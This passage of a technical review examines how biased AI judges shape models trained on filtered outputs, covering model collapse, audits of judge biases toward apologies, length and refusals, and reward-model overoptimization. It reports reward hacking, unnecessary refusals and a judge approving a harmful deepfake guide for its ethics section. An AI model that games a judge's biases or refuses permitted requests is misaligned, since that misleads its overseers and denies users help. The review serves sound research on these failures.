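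The new estimate contains sampling error from the generated data, error from the verifier's bias, and some of the chance error in the original estimate. Filtering reduces the error inherited from the original estimate. A round improves the estimate if this inherited error falls by more than the other two errors add, which is likely when the real dataset was small and the verifier is fairly accurate.

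Each round adds fresh noise to the outputs, so some of them always fall outside the range that the verifier accepts. Rejecting these moves the estimate toward the verifier's centre again. As long as the number of accepted outputs keeps growing, the estimate converges to that centre. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same centre.

Suppose the true value of a single weight is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, the first estimate is 7, and each round halves the distance to 11. The estimates are then 7, 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, with errors of 3, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The best time to stop is after the second round, but this can't be detected from inside the loop, because the verifier keeps accepting a larger share of the data. With more rounds the error approaches 1, which is still smaller than the initial error of 3. If the first estimate had been 9.5, the error would have grown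 from 0.5 towards 1.

In a simulation of 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre rather than to the true weights, as predicted. A test with handwritten digits was closer to practice. The generator started from 500 real images, and the verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. After 40 rounds with a strong verifier, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse. Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images for each digit separately, because otherwise the easiest digits to draw would have made up most of the training set.

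Their language test doesn't show what a biased judge does. They had SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset over 15 rounds, and kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. They call this filter an oracle, meaning that it has access to the correct answers. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. But the final evaluation used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so a bias in that score, such as a preference for some length or phrasing, would have counted as improvement.

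### Filtering as a cure for model collapse

The language test extends a single-round experiment by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*. Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when developers train models on unfiltered model output, and Feng et al. ask how good a verifier must be to prevent it. They consider questions with two possible labels. If the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones, the new model learns the task perfectly from unlimited data as long as the generator's error rate is below

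p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If the generator's error rate is above p*, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. By the odds formula, p* is the error rate at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. For a judge that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 75%.

Feng and colleagues trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, then used it to label millions of new matrices. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered labels was worse than the generator, while perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy. They also tried verifiers that passed every correct solution and a random fraction of the wrong ones. With 10 million labels, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, meaning the verifier could pass roughly half of the wrong solutions.

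The verifier's mistakes were random, so these results are encouraging about noise but provide little evidence about bias. A judge with the same overall accuracy might make most of its mistakes on one topic, and the model could then learn the wrong answer on that topic while doing well everywhere else.

A third experiment shows how hard it can be to predict which model will judge well. Feng et al. had Llama 2 write news summaries and compared ways of selecting which ones to train on. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model was better at summarising, but its selections were about as good as random ones. Keeping the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability worked better, perhaps because these were easy to learn. But a preference for predictable text is also a bias. In other tasks it might favour a stock refusal, and a word-overlap score on news summaries wouldn't detect that.

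### The same loop without a judge

If a trait grows even when nobody selects for it, that growth was not imported from a judge. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested for such growth in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They trained a model on examples of one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they call bliss. The model then generated data, a fresh copy of the original model was trained on all of it without filtering, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100. Roe et al. counted a run as amplification if, at the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

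The traits mostly persisted or faded. They were amplified in 12 of the 270 runs that trained models on free-form documents. Amplification was also rare when models trained on answers to users, and it depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew in runs that began with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle in runs that began with 26. The bliss trait held steady with 250 or 1,000 generated answers per cycle.

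Chance could explain much of this. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and each new model shows it exactly as often as its training data does. With 30 answers per cycle, sampling alone gives the trait's frequency a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points after six cycles, compared with about 4 points with 1,000 answers. Population geneticists call this drift. The replications are also consistent with it. When Roe and colleagues reran four amplifying cases with new random seeds, most of the growth disappeared. It recurred in none of ten runs for superstitious optimism and in five of ten for sycophancy. When they also retrained the first model, it recurred in no run. Some of the document-training cases held up better under changed settings, so drift probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

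The trait fades because each fresh copy starts without it and learns it imperfectly. If each copy picks up 90% of the previous copy's trait, only 35% is left after ten cycles. The effect is the same as if 10% of the data came from the original model. If the original model lacks the trait, a judge would have to favour it by a ratio of more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to make it grow. The judge in the refusal example would do so, with its ratio of 1.357. Roe et al. used no judge in these runs, so they did not test whether a biased judge would make the trait grow instead of fade.

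Roe and colleagues' experiments with DPO gave a different result. In every pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original one, to represent users who always prefer newer outputs. When each cycle continued training the latest model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the growth stopped after the second cycle.

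The DPO runs effectively include a judge. If the latest model is more mystical than the original, preferring its answers means preferring mystical ones, and DPO also pushes the model away from the plainer alternative. Restarting limits this because the original model's habits return in every cycle, which is also why restarting makes traits fade. In filtering, continuing from the latest model should likewise remove the ceiling on a judge's bias, though the bias would probably grow more slowly without DPO's push away from rejected answers.

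The strongest amplification usually damaged the text. By the end, one superstitiously optimistic model wrote little but lucky emojis. Under continual DPO, sentences became much shorter but coherence scores often stayed high, so a user would be more likely to overlook a growing bias in a model trained that way. Roe et al. used small training sets and only 12 test questions per trait, which is very different from commercial practice.

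### Biases the model already has

An older theory seems to contradict these findings. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning, which cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner starts with the same prior, or initial beliefs about which rules are likely. It updates these beliefs on its predecessor's data, discards any rule that fails a filter, adopts the most probable of the rest, and produces data for its successor. Ren et al. prove that such a chain eventually settles on a rule that the prior favours among those the filter allows.

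Several language models behaved roughly this way when they passed examples along in their prompts, with no change to their weights. In a puzzle about which objects turn on a light, Ren and colleagues named one object "screen" and added an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Where the evidence was weak, the models' belief that the screen was "off" grew to near certainty at five of the six strengths of the instruction. This happened even with an accurate checker. In one version of GPT-3.5, 80% of the chains ended with the screen off when there was no filter, and 100% did when an external program checked every rule against the examples. The examples were consistent with the screen being on or off, so rules that had it off could pass the check.

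Ren et al. also trained Llama 2 with repeated DPO, using another language model as the judge to choose the better answers. Llama 2's answers grew longer, but the growth slowed when Ren et al. told the judge to prefer concise answers. The increase therefore can't be due to the trained model's prior alone.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, extend the theory to fine-tuning. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations on 50,000 passages per generation, restarting from the same base model each time. Without a filter, the language grew steadily more regular. The share of regular verb forms in their English test set rose from 62% to 87%, and errors such as "wringed" for "wrung" appeared by the third generation. The link between sentence structure and meaning, however, strengthened from 0.41 to 0.47 on their scale over three generations and then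 fell to 0.31.

That rise and fall doesn't match the steady amplification in the earlier theory. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the change from prompts to weights, and argue that fine-tuning can at first reorganise language into a more systematic form. Their filters are more relevant to judges, because in this case the drift came from the training loop and the judge's selection limited it. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made almost no difference to the link between structure and meaning, which ended at 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions held it at 0.48. The same filter slowed the spread of regular verbs, which reached 71%.

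*Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, leaned further to the political right as it was repeatedly retrained on its own text. The drift continued even with measures that reduced model collapse.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Iterated learning theory predicts that the tendencies a model already has will grow, and a preference for regular verbs is one of them. Roe and colleagues instead planted traits that their models did not have. The theory would predict that these traits fade when training restarts from the original model, and that they fade more slowly with larger datasets, because more evidence outweighs the prior. Wang's result fits if GPT-2 already favoured right-leaning continuations, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

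The proof by Ren et al. also assumes that each learner adopts the single most probable rule. Suppose the prior gives one style a 60% weight and another 40%. Learners who always adopt the more probable style can end up using only the first. Learners who choose a style at random, in proportion to how probable they think it is, end up using the first 60% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed this second result, and Guo et al. build on it. Fine-tuned models may lie between these cases, depending partly on how developers sample from them.

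Guo and colleagues excluded the least likely words and sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words more likely. A word form with an 80% chance of being chosen rises to 85%, and if the next model learns the new probability exactly, the following round raises it again. The changes came sooner at lower temperatures but still occurred at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This kind of sampling favours common answers much as a judge might, even though no judge scores them.

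Whether evasive refusals increase may depend mainly on which model the developers restart from. A pretrained model with no safety training seldom refuses, so restarting from it should work against a judge's bias toward refusals. A chat model that already refuses too readily could come to refuse even more often, even without any judge.

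## Audits of the biases judges have

The calculations so far took the judge's bias as given. To measure it, an auditor adds a feature to an answer that should make no difference, such as an apology or a neater layout, and checks whether the verdict moves. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, write this as a condition. A judge told to apply a criterion p is distracted by a feature f if

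R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

where R is the judge's rating, x the prompt, y the answer, and y_f the same answer with the feature added. Both versions must satisfy p equally well.

It is hard to change only the feature an audit is testing. Most longer answers also say more, so a test for length bias has to add length without adding information. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test, padded 23 answers with repetitive lists and counted how often judges preferred the padded version. Auditors usually have a language model rewrite the answers, and it may change more than they asked for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a model rewrite an answer to be vague and then write a specific version of about the same length, so the auditor can compare two texts that both carry the rewriting model's habits.

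Audits also differ in which answer gets the feature. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds equations and headers to wrong answers and reduces correct ones to plain text. This tests whether formatting can outweigh correctness, but because it changes both answers, the effect is probably larger than it would be if only one were formatted.

### An apology in front of the same answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, audited 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on choosing the safer of two answers. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The 2,303 pairs of answers came from older chat models, and half of the pairs were on child sexual abuse.

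The audit made five kinds of changes. It added an apology and a refusal before the full original answer, cited a fake source, added a closing offer of more help, reworded the answer at greater length, or swapped the order of the pair. In the tie test, each judge compared an answer with its own altered copy, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the altered copy's win percentage minus the original's. In the win-rate test, the answers came from two different models, and the score is the change in one model's win rate when all its answers have the change being tested.

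| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
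| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

When two answers were identical except that one opened with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic one safer. An apology changed its verdicts much less when the answers themselves differed, presumably because they also differed in how harmful they were. Rejection sampling probably falls between these two cases, since several answers from one model resemble each other more than answers from different models do. Command R penalized apologies, so the bias isn't universal.

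The longer rewordings shifted win rates by at most about 2 points, and in the tie test most of the judges that reacted preferred the shorter version. However, the judges' instructions included an example in which an answer ties with its own rewording, which may have taught them to ignore this change. The fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points, but it cited a made-up web page, so this is weak evidence of how judges treat real citations. The offer of more help hardly mattered. Order shifted win rates by up to 29 points, but developers can turn that bias into noise by randomising the order.

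Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. The most robust jury had three members, chosen partly because their biases pulled in opposite directions, but apologies and order still swayed it. Two of its members, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, favour apologies, and a vote can't remove a bias that most of the jurors share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that sampling repeated verdicts adds little when the errors are correlated. Choosing different models may not help much either. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for computer code, found nearly the same ranking of biases in two Qwen models that differ in size and training.

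### Newer judges

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for 12 biases in 11 language models that write out verdicts and in seven reward models. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. To test for style biases, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a stylistic feature to the worse answer and tone it down in the better one. The table shows, for some of the judges, the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

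| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
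| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

The better judges of 2025 are clearly more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo, though none of those tested is a current frontier model. Formatting changed at least 12% of every judge's correct verdicts.

These rates overstate the bias of the better judges, because rewriting also turned wrong verdicts into correct ones. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. Switches that cancel out are closer to noise than to bias, although a judge that favors one feature and penalizes another could also produce them when the tests are pooled.

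The choice of test pairs may have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the rewritten pairs and dropped those where it no longer preferred the better answer. For length, only 291 of 500 pairs remained. Some rewrites had no doubt changed the quality of the answers, but the check also removes pairs where length swayed Gemini's own choice, so the benchmark may miss biases that strong judges share.

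A list of 12 biases also includes only those that researchers thought to test. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias, and the judge under test picks a winner and explains its choice. When the judge picks wrongly, it must defend its reasoning further, and the teacher looks for new biases in these explanations. The teacher then writes each suspected bias into a separate set of questions with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the list and the search continues.

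The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for novel information. The biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. But Lai and colleagues count a candidate as a bias if it raises the error rate at all, and with about 620 questions the rate can easily move by a point or two by chance. Some of the listed biases may therefore not be real, and keeping only the candidates that raised the error rate inflates the average.

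They also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from 6,200 altered pairs. They kept the pairs on which Qwen3-32B chose wrongly whichever answer came first, and checked them by hand, which left 1,178. GPT-4o chose wrongly on 74.7% of these and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. Because the pairs were selected this way, these figures can't be used to estimate how often judges err in general. But GPT-4o did much worse than guessing, which suggests that it shares biases with Qwen3-32B, a different company's model.

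On length, Lai and colleagues got a very different result from the safety audit. When the teacher roughly doubled the length of the worse answers, a Llama judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%. Cutting the answers back to about their old length returned it to 24.6%. The judge was smaller than most in the safety audit and was assessing general quality instead of safety, and the longer answers may have seemed to offer more. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose an answer is tracked its length closely, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But judges can detect length without rewarding it, so a developer would need to test the judge with its actual instructions.

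### How judges score refusals

Models seldom put an apology in front of a full answer, so the paracetamol example needs a different test, in which the judge sees a harmless question with both a helpful answer and a refusal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses such pairs, with a rubric for penalising unnecessary refusals. But the rubric also includes a statement that the prompt is safe, which a judge in a training loop would have to work out for itself and could get wrong. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky, reports that the word "illegal" could lead judges to label as toxic a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal.

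Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared judges' choices with users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons when users voted, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B judged. After adjusting for length and the type of opposing answer, refusing on ethical grounds lowered the win rate by 32 percentage points with users and 12 with GPT-4o. Refusing for technical reasons, such as a lack of live data, lowered it by about 20 points with both, so GPT-4o's leniency was specific to ethical refusals.

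Even so, both GPT-4o and users preferred ordinary answers to refusals. If ties count as half a win, an ethical refusal beat an ordinary answer about 40% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 28% with users. If a fifth of a model's answers were such refusals, best-of-2 selection would reduce them to about 17% with GPT-4o and 13% with users. GPT-4o is biased toward refusals compared with users, but training on its choices would still make refusals rarer. The estimate is rough because Pasch pooled all prompts without checking which were harmless, and some of the refusals were surely right.

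The stated purpose of a request also affects which replies judges prefer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used five reward models and GPT-4o to score five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to a full answer. On innocent-looking questions, most of these judges favoured answering when the motive was harmless and refusing when it was malicious. On questions that looked harmful, two reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Few real users explain their motives, so the choice of reward model could decide whether refusals become more or less common.

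Zheng and colleagues also asked 480 people to rate the replies. Apart from full answers, people most liked partial answers, which give general information without usable detail. The reward models often scored these lowest. The judges therefore disagreed with users, but the low scores may be fair because the partial answers were vague by design.

A style marker can also get a harmful answer accepted. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a step-by-step reply about making a deepfake advertisement without the spokesperson's permission. The judge accepted it, citing the short section on ethics at the end. This is a single case, but if a judge regularly accepted harmful answers for this reason, training on the answers it approved would teach a model to add such sections.

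### From a preference to an acceptance rate

Most of these audits report how often one answer beats another, whereas the odds formula needs acceptance rates. Best-of-2 is the easiest case. Suppose a share p of a model's answers open with an apology, and an apologetic answer beats a plain one with probability w. The winner is apologetic if both candidates are, or if only one is and it wins, so

new share = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

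For GPT-4 Turbo, the tie test gives a w of about 0.985. The win-rate test gives 0.65 if the 15 points are added to 50%. If 20% of answers apologize at the start, that share rises to 35.5% with the first value of w and 24.8% with the second.

With a pass-or-fail judge, the gap again depends on the threshold. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for plain and apologetic answers, a w of 0.65 means an apology adds about 0.54 standard deviations to the score. If 70% of plain answers pass, 86% of apologetic ones do, and apologies rise from 20% to 23% of the training set. If only 10% of plain answers pass, 23% of apologetic ones do, and apologies rise to 37%.

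This conversion assumes that an apology counts for as much when the judge sees one answer at a time as when it compares two. Tripathi and colleagues found that style counts for less when answers are scored separately. They took pairs that four open models had already judged and made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge saw both answers together, and in about 9% when it scored each separately from 1 to 7. In another test, both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them side by side, although ties were allowed. A developer who filters on individual scores should therefore expect a smaller bias than a pairwise audit suggests.

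Measuring acceptance rates on the model's own samples, in the format used in training, avoids the conversion. An audit with edited answers can then help explain why the rates differ.

### Where audits fall short

The variation in a feature among the model's own samples limits how much selection can change it, and edited answers don't show that variation. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of them, Llama-3-8B 11.1% and Airavata-7B 40.7%. If each model were equally likely to refuse every prompt, one round of selection by the judge from the earlier refusal example would raise these rates to 0.35%, 14.5% and 48.2%.

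Even those estimates may be too high. Al Hasan and Biswas always took the model's most probable next word, which gives one answer per prompt. Llama-3-8B might have a one-in-nine chance of refusing any prompt, or it might always refuse the same ninth of the prompts. In the second case, choosing among its answers to a single prompt can't change how often it refuses. Only sampling several answers to each prompt would show which is true.

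High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is robust. In the safety audit, Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often but still had a 66-point preference for apologies, while apologies hardly affected Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because the annotators could choose the better-written answer when both were equally safe. But Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in reward models. Two of them were almost equally accurate on unaltered pairs, at 83.1% and 83.0%, yet altering the pairs reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

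Even a judge that closely matches a trusted reference on a fixed test can reward the wrong behaviour during training. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will often agree with people. Training on that judge's choices can end the agreement, because apologising is easier to learn than safe behaviour and the model may learn to do it in unsafe answers too. An audit before the first round therefore doesn't establish that the judge will be reliable in later ones, and developers need to repeat it on new samples as the model changes.

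## Experiments with a trusted reference judge

An audit tests a judge on answers that already exist. To follow the judge's errors through training, researchers need a measure of true quality at every stage, and paying people to rate that many answers is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a second judge instead of people, and many later experiments copy their design.

A large reward model, the reference judge, stands in for true quality. It labels pairs of answers, and a smaller judge learns from those labels. Only the smaller judge then selects answers or supplies the reward, while the reference judge scores the results. If the smaller judge's score keeps rising while the reference score falls, selection has started to favour answers that the smaller judge overrates. In the original experiments the reference judge had 6 billion parameters, the smaller judges had between 3 million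 and 3 billion, and the language models were versions of GPT-3.

The reference judge, like any second judge, can't reveal errors it shares with the first, and here its labels pass on its own biases. An example from Gao and colleagues shows that it can be wrong. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small judge picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, but from 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the reference judge scored higher than the sponge.

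### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved a model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They set the starting model's average reference score to zero and fitted two curves to the reference score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

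The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where it has risen by α²/(4β). It falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about best-of-147. If fine-tuning is exact and the judge ranks answers consistently, repeated rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round with a larger n, so the same curve applies to a filtering loop.

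| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | d | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 3.18 | 0.65 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 3.59 | 0.37 |

The smaller judge's score would rise in every row. Quality stays close to its peak from the third round to the fifth, which would give a developer with this judge some room for error, but most of the gain is gone by the tenth. Some loops select more strongly. For example, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) samples 32 answers per prompt and repeats until the reward levels off, and two exact rounds of that would equal best-of-1,024.

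Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to what they call extremal Goodhart. A judge learns a rule that works on ordinary answers, and selection pushes the answers out of the range where the rule works. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, selection keeps making answers longer after the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in related experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

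### Judge size, training data and retraining

Larger judges had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for judges of every size, and larger judges helped by slowing the decline in quality.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, judges of all sizes did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped. Training on four times as many comparisons made a difference, but only if they were new ones rather than the same comparisons repeated four times. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

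Poor labels can make the decline start at values of n that developers use. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the judge's training labels were wrong, which is about how often human annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. In the paper's own tests, with little training data, it got worse beyond n = 32.

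As explained earlier, noise in a judge's verdicts does limited harm, but noise in its training labels is more dangerous. A trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the mistakes it learned from bad labels persist, and repeated selection can keep favouring answers it wrongly scores highly.

Developers can also retrain the judge as the model changes. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k stages, each with a fresh judge, would raise the final quality by β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances sum to d.

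Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter reference judge to label new answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a small judge on the labels, and then trained the language model against the small judge. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains tailed off after the third, and no setting eliminated it. Training the small judge on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the language model from its original checkpoint in each round was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Models that built on the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

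### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, but grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. A safe distance for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

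The two methods look more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller judge. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two judges' scores at first, but reached a higher peak score from the reference judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had similarly found that people rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally at the same average reward, although the PPO model had moved further from its starting point. The smaller judge's score is thus a better basis than KL divergence for applying results from one method to the other.

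That paper also ran best-of-n on ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with human-written summaries. Quality degraded much sooner than with reward models. This adds to the doubts about the earlier experiments that filtered news summaries by word overlap.

Unlike the previous two results, *Echo Chamber* (2025) tests fine-tuning on selected answers. It used models with 150 million parameters, pretrained on a mix of three mathematics datasets. PPO moved the models toward one dataset's format. Three rounds of fine-tuning on correct samples, starting from the original model each time, gave lower accuracy than PPO and no strong preference for any format. *Echo Chamber* suggests that the restarts slowed the shift. The experiment selected samples for correctness, so it doesn't measure a judge's bias, but it suggests that a filtering loop with restarts would import less of that bias than reinforcement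 learning with the same number of samples.

A penalty on KL divergence is the usual protection in reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO's results also get worse when it moves a model far enough from its starting point, even though DPO trains no separate reward model.

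### How much improvement the judge's data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A judge trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random answers is on average no more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Separately, a model that has moved by a KL divergence of K can't have improved by more than σ√(2K). Only some of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt, and if that fraction is p, the two limits combine to

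improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the model further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. A judge with plenty of training data overall may therefore still support little selection on a topic that few of its comparisons covered, such as overdoses.

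To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and smaller judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on new prompts. With the smallest judge, the peak reference score fitted the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or its square root fitted badly. Growth was still slow when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

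The experiments did not include training a language model on the selected answers. The theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so no shared feature, such as length, links the quality of different answers. Real judges learn from such features, which is how they acquire biases. The formula therefore gives a limit on how much a judge can help, but doesn't predict how much harm a biased judge will do.

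### When more candidates start to hurt

Whether quality must eventually fall is a separate matter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a result that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. Yano and colleagues show that, for problems with a right answer, it depends on the judge's scores. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed, there are four cases:

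| | Correct answers' scores vary more | Incorrect answers' scores vary more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy keeps rising toward 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls toward zero |
| Incorrect answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises toward 100% | Accuracy keeps falling toward zero |

The effect of selection depends mainly on the judge's average scores for correct and incorrect answers when n is small, and on the spread of those scores when n is large. Best-of-2 beats a single sample whenever the judge prefers the correct answer in more than half of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Pairwise audits measure only this preference rate, so they can't show whether best-of-1,000 will help.

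In the top right case, incorrect answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose correct answers score one standard deviation higher on average. The crossover comes at about n = 7 if the incorrect answers' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, but at about n = 270,000 if they are spread 1.2 times as widely. The formula is rough, particularly at small n, and it ignores how common each kind of answer is. But it shows that the crossover depends heavily on the spread of scores, which audits seldom report.

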